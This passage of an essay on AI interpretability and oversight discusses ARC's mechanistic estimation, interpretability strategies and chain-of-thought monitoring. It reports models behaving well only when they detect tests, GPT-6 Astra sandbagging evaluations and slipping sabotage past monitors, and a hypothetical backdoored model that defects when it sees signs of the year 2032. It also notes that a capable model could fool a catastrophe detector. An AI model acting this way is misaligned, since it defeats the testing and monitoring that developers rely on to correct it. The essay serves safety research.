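| Claude 3.5 Haiku, line breaks | Variation in the character count that 11 attention heads account for | 97% |
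| Claude 3.5 Haiku, line breaks | How often a simple boundary ranks a place for a break above a place without one | 91% |
| 18-layer model, text in general | Next tokens that the substitute reproduces, easy ones excluded | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, varied inputs | Inputs for which tracing gave satisfying insight | about 25% |

The results fall as the behaviour becomes broader, as a pessimist about large models would expect. But the table can't show how fast understanding declines with size, because no measure was applied to both the planner and a language model. Also, the count of labelled channels and the 25% for tracing are the researchers' own judgements, while the other figures are calculated.

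Even when a high percentage is explained, the remaining error can matter. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the character count from an early stage of the model, and the probes were typically off by about five characters. That is a small part of a 150-character line, but it is as long as a common word, so it could lead to a wrong judgement about whether the next word fits.

Even a wrong explanation can account for a high percentage of the variation. Another probe, based on the assumption that the count lay along a straight line, accounted for 98.5%. That result alone would have led people to conclude that the model stores the count as a single number, but the rotation that finds the end of a line of text needs a curve. The experiments that changed the model and checked the effects are more convincing, although their results can sometimes fit several explanations too.

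Nobody can say what percentage of a whole language model has been explained, because nobody has a list of everything it does. An earlier analysis grouped the predictions of a model with only 70 million parameters by the skills they seemed to require, and line breaking was one of the top 400 groups, according to Gurnee and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far more capable than that model, and its developer has since released much stronger ones.

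## What oversight can rest on when nobody recognises the solution

Companies already deploy and have to supervise models whose algorithms nobody can explain. How serious this is depends on what a supervisor needs to find out.

### What a supervisor has to know

A developer can measure how often a network fails by running it on many inputs and counting the failures, without knowing anything about its algorithm. Noticing a change of mechanism may not require understanding the mechanism either, just as a driver can hear that an engine sounds different before knowing what is wrong with it. Software could raise an alarm when an ordinary answer comes from an unusual pattern of activations.

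Judging why a system acts is much harder when only its behaviour is visible. Suppose one model answers honestly whoever is asking, and another answers honestly only when it detects a test. If every question comes from a tester, both give the same answers, and a person can tell them apart only by recognising what their intermediate steps do.

Predicting how a system will behave in new conditions usually depends on the same knowledge. The Jane Street network computed MD5 correctly only for inputs of up to 32 characters. Tests on short texts would not have revealed the fault, but someone who could read the first seven layers might have predicted it.

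Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, gives the more worrying example of a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032. It behaves well until it finds them, then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. If the trigger depended on a hash function, testers might have no practical way to construct an input that sets it off. Hilton hopes that a method that examines the model's internals could find the branch in the computation instead.

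Even a failure rate is hard to measure when it is very low. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a billion random tests have about a 37% chance of finding no failures. Such low rates matter because they can rise sharply when conditions change, as the rate would for Hilton's model in 2032.

### An explanation that only a program reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model produces catastrophic outputs without relying on random sampling or needing anyone to recognise the model's algorithm. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts with a "catastrophe detector", which automatically labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers would search for the kinds of input that set off the detector most often, and train the model to set it off less. They would need a new estimate of the rate at every stage, and sampling is far too slow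 if catastrophes are rare.

ARC expects neural networks to contain structures too complex for people to understand fully. It therefore wants to explain a network in a formal language that a program called an estimator can use. The explanation could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. ARC calls this a non-human understanding. A developer would have a reason to accept the result without recognising the solution, like the reader of a computer-found formula for the largest of eight numbers.

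A simple example shows what the estimator could gain. Suppose the detector goes off only if an output meets three conditions, and each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Somebody who knew nothing about this structure would need about 10¹⁸ samples to expect to see one catastrophe. At a billion samples a second, that would take more than 30 years. Someone who knew it could estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results, using about 3 million samples in total.

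The shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If all three held on the same inputs, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. The explanation therefore has to capture how the parts of a network affect one another, as well as what each part does. ARC accepts that real networks will have far more complicated structure than this example.

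### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an estimator which, given a suitable explanation of a particular network, predicts that network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. The estimator must be mechanistic, meaning that it computes its answer from the network's structure.

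If G is the estimate, A is the true average and V is the variance of the network's outputs, the estimator has to satisfy

(G − A)² ≤ ε²V

in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the squared error that sampling would produce, on average, with that many runs. For a network that fails 5% of the time, V is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With 10,000 runs, ε is 0.01, so the estimate has to be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true rate.

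As stated, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network two inputs, c and x. The estimator has to predict the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its squared error, averaged over c, has to meet the same kind of bound. For example, c could be the topic of a conversation and x its wording. The estimator would then have to predict the network's average output for each topic, and a short explanation could not list all the answers.

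ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its rule of thumb is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 on-off switches as input, which gives about a million combinations, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0. The network then outputs 1 on all 100 combinations tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give about 0.0001, because it would update only the 100 tested combinations and keep the estimate of 0 for the rest.

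ARC argues that if a network always returns 1, there must be a short explanation of why it does, and that an estimator should answer 1 only when it has that explanation, even though any other answer looks absurd for such a network. The same rule stops an estimator from concluding that a model is safe just because it behaved well in a hundred tests.

ARC believes the principle because, in its view, every surprising average comes either from structure, which an explanation can describe, or from chance, which the estimator can handle by checking cases. Imagine a circuit with 100 binary inputs that returns 1 about 49% of the time, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. This may be because several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which the explanation can describe. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and 502 of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then only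 has to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can check the 1,024 combinations.

The bound alone would not be enough for rare catastrophes. With a million runs and a true probability of 10⁻¹⁸, it allows an error of 10⁻¹², so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. ARC is also relying on the hope that a mechanistic estimator which matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

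### What works for random networks

ARC achieved its clearest success in 2026 with networks that have wide layers and random weights. Its method is easiest to follow for a single ReLU unit. If the unit's input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output is exactly

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006, while the formula gives the answer immediately.

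In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input roughly follows a bell curve. The method calculates each unit's mean and variance, along with how pairs of units vary together, then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. For greater accuracy, it also tracks how groups of three or four units vary together, which corrects for departures from a bell curve. Mathematicians call all these quantities cumulants.

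*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that, for a fixed number of layers, the best version of its method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, if the network is wide enough and the estimate must be very accurate. The proof covers units with polynomial functions, so the researchers tested ReLU networks experimentally. With 256 units in each layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The researchers' programs often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised them.

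The results for rare events are more relevant to oversight. The researchers set a threshold that the networks' outputs seldom exceeded, and gave their method about as much computing as 5,695 samples would need. The method's typical error was less than 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which 5,695 samples would almost always miss.

### The gap to trained networks

ARC's method depends on the network being random, which a model that someone might deploy is not. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that the method ignores particular relationships among large groups of units that training can make important. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, where a statement is proved for the smallest number and then shown to remain true each time the number increases by one. The missing step is a way to update the explanation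 each time gradient descent changes the weights.

ARC's earlier experiments on trained networks had mixed results. Hilton describes tests on language models with one to four layers, which estimated the probability of a rare event in which the model ranks a particular word, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. A method that used the model's internal activations did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias. The method used only the end of the network, so the experiments did not test full mechanistic estimation.

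ARC now plans to follow a network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it forms. One reason, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal account from 2026, is that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than what the program does. If a network's algorithm were scrambled in this way, nobody could recover it from the weights after training. ARC conjectures that building the explanation during training would take no more computing than the training itself. It thinks avoiding a catastrophe would be easily worth doubling the computing used.

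According to the same account, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and continued failure would be a bad sign. Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, expects to concentrate on this research for six months. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he bets on two claims. He thinks it very likely that every regular pattern in a computation has a good explanation, and less than 50-50 that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the pattern. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

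### Finding the explanation and trusting the detector

Christiano argues from the history of mathematics that explanations can be found. People discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and then explained them by hand. He hopes that if gradient descent can find more complicated patterns, it can also find their explanations. But mathematicians tend to work on patterns they have some hope of explaining, so their record may be too encouraging. ARC is looking for good estimates and does not require proofs, so unsolved problems, such as whether the Antihydra machine ever halts, are not clear counterexamples.

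An estimator also needs a correct explanation, but ARC doesn't require it to check the one it receives. Unlike a compact proof, an estimator could give false reassurance if its explanation were wrong. ARC would rely on a guarantee that its method is accurate on average over many training runs. People could not check the explanation for a particular model by reading it, so they would have to trust the process that produced it.

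The catastrophe detector is a separate weakness. ARC concedes that a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. A perfect estimate would then give only the probability that the detector goes off, which could be tiny even if real catastrophes were common. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes choosing what to align a model to as the most neglected part of ARC's programme.

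A commenter on *Returning to ARC* thinks no detector could be good enough, because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on facts outside the model. An employee who doesn't follow instructions may be careless, or may have realised the manager was mistaken. This is a good objection to using a failure rate as a complete test of alignment, but it applies less to narrower questions, such as whether a model copied a file without permission.

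Christiano's answers to other commenters show how ARC would deal with questions about why a model acts. If a chess program sometimes decided not to play well, ARC's estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games, because the explanation would include whatever makes trying lead to wins. It would never report that the program was not trying. Similarly, developers could ask for the probability that something would look badly wrong if they investigated an incident. Christiano expects that probability to jump if a model began an attempt to take control, unless investigators would not notice the attempt. Because the estimator would predict what investigators would see instead of judging the model's motives, it could provide a warning even if nobody understood what the model was doing.

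### Partial understanding that is useful now

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved in almost the opposite direction, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and judges each method by whether it helps with a measurable task on a current model.

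Its main example comes from Anthropic, where researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 their usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers compared its activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model worked, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They were able to repair a test that had stopped working even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete.

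Nanda's team gives several reasons for abandoning full explanations. Networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Current models also work through long sequences of actions, while most interpretability methods suit a single prediction. The team had expected classifiers based on sparse autoencoders to hold up better on new kinds of data because people could read their features, but they mostly did not. The team learned more from such practical tests than from months of making the autoencoders more accurate.

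Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives the opposing view in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. The programmer doesn't know why the fix helped, so can't predict when it will stop helping. Someone who understands the mechanism is more likely to know which changes would break it. This matters because future models may be very different from current ones.

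Gao also thinks full explanations are becoming more realistic. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, but it does so in new models that it trains to have few connections. Gao accepts that this technique cannot scale to the most advanced models. He also acknowledges that existing methods score exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise for an explanation.

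One commenter replies that people cannot fully understand a model, because even a narrow question about it can be answered with certainty only if nothing elsewhere in the network interferes. ARC's unreadable explanations would avoid this difficulty, since no person has to hold them in mind. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the other side, arguing that researchers who judge every method by its task results will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it produced any understanding.

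The Sonnet example gives Nanda's team limited support. The sudden drop to 0% was suspicious, and the researchers already had the idea of a model that recognises tests, so they knew what to look for. The example gives much less reason to expect partial methods to find a mechanism nobody had thought of.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can search this text for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended this monitoring but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. Written reasoning can also be wrong, as Claude's description of carrying the 1 showed.

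In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. This was less reassuring by September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra controls its reasoning better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and says that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol, but still concludes that developers need ways to audit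 models besides reading their reasoning.

Astra's design may add to the problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that the model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly without producing text between passes. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited this technique to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring could become harder for reasons unrelated to design. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that monitoring would get harder as models become more intelligent, though it relied on indirect measures.

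More text can mislead a monitor. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026) describes a British government test in which one OpenAI model missed 19% of another's violations when it saw only a record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained why, and OpenAI did not publish the number of cases. The decline may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that further training made models' reasoning more informative about their answers.

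### A short solution inside a large model

Suppose a large model contains a procedure of a few dozen weights that is as hard to read as Massalin's four instructions. It gives the right answer on almost every input but does something harmful under one rare condition. Random tests would probably never trigger that condition. The model's written reasoning might not mention the procedure, because a model can run such a short procedure between one word and the next, as Claude does when it adds 36 and 59.

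Nanda's team would have a good chance of finding the procedure if it affected a result somebody was measuring. They might then suppress it without knowing how it works. But finding a direction by comparing prompts, as the Anthropic researchers did, requires prompts that differ in the relevant concept, and nobody can write those for a concept they don't have.

Gao's aim of full understanding suits a short procedure better, because researchers with a method that worked on large models could isolate the circuit and list every connection. They might still not know what it was for, but they could study it for as long as necessary. The greater danger is that they would give it a familiar label that fitted most of its behaviour but left out the rare condition.

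ARC's approach would not require anyone to recognise the procedure. But the procedure's small size would not help the current method, which relies on irregularities averaging out across wide layers. ARC doesn't yet know how to match sampling in narrow networks, even random ones. If it solved that problem and could also handle trained networks, its estimator could reveal a failure rate that ordinary tests would miss, provided the catastrophe detector flagged the harm. Developers could then train the model until the rate fell, though they might never learn what condition had triggered the failures.
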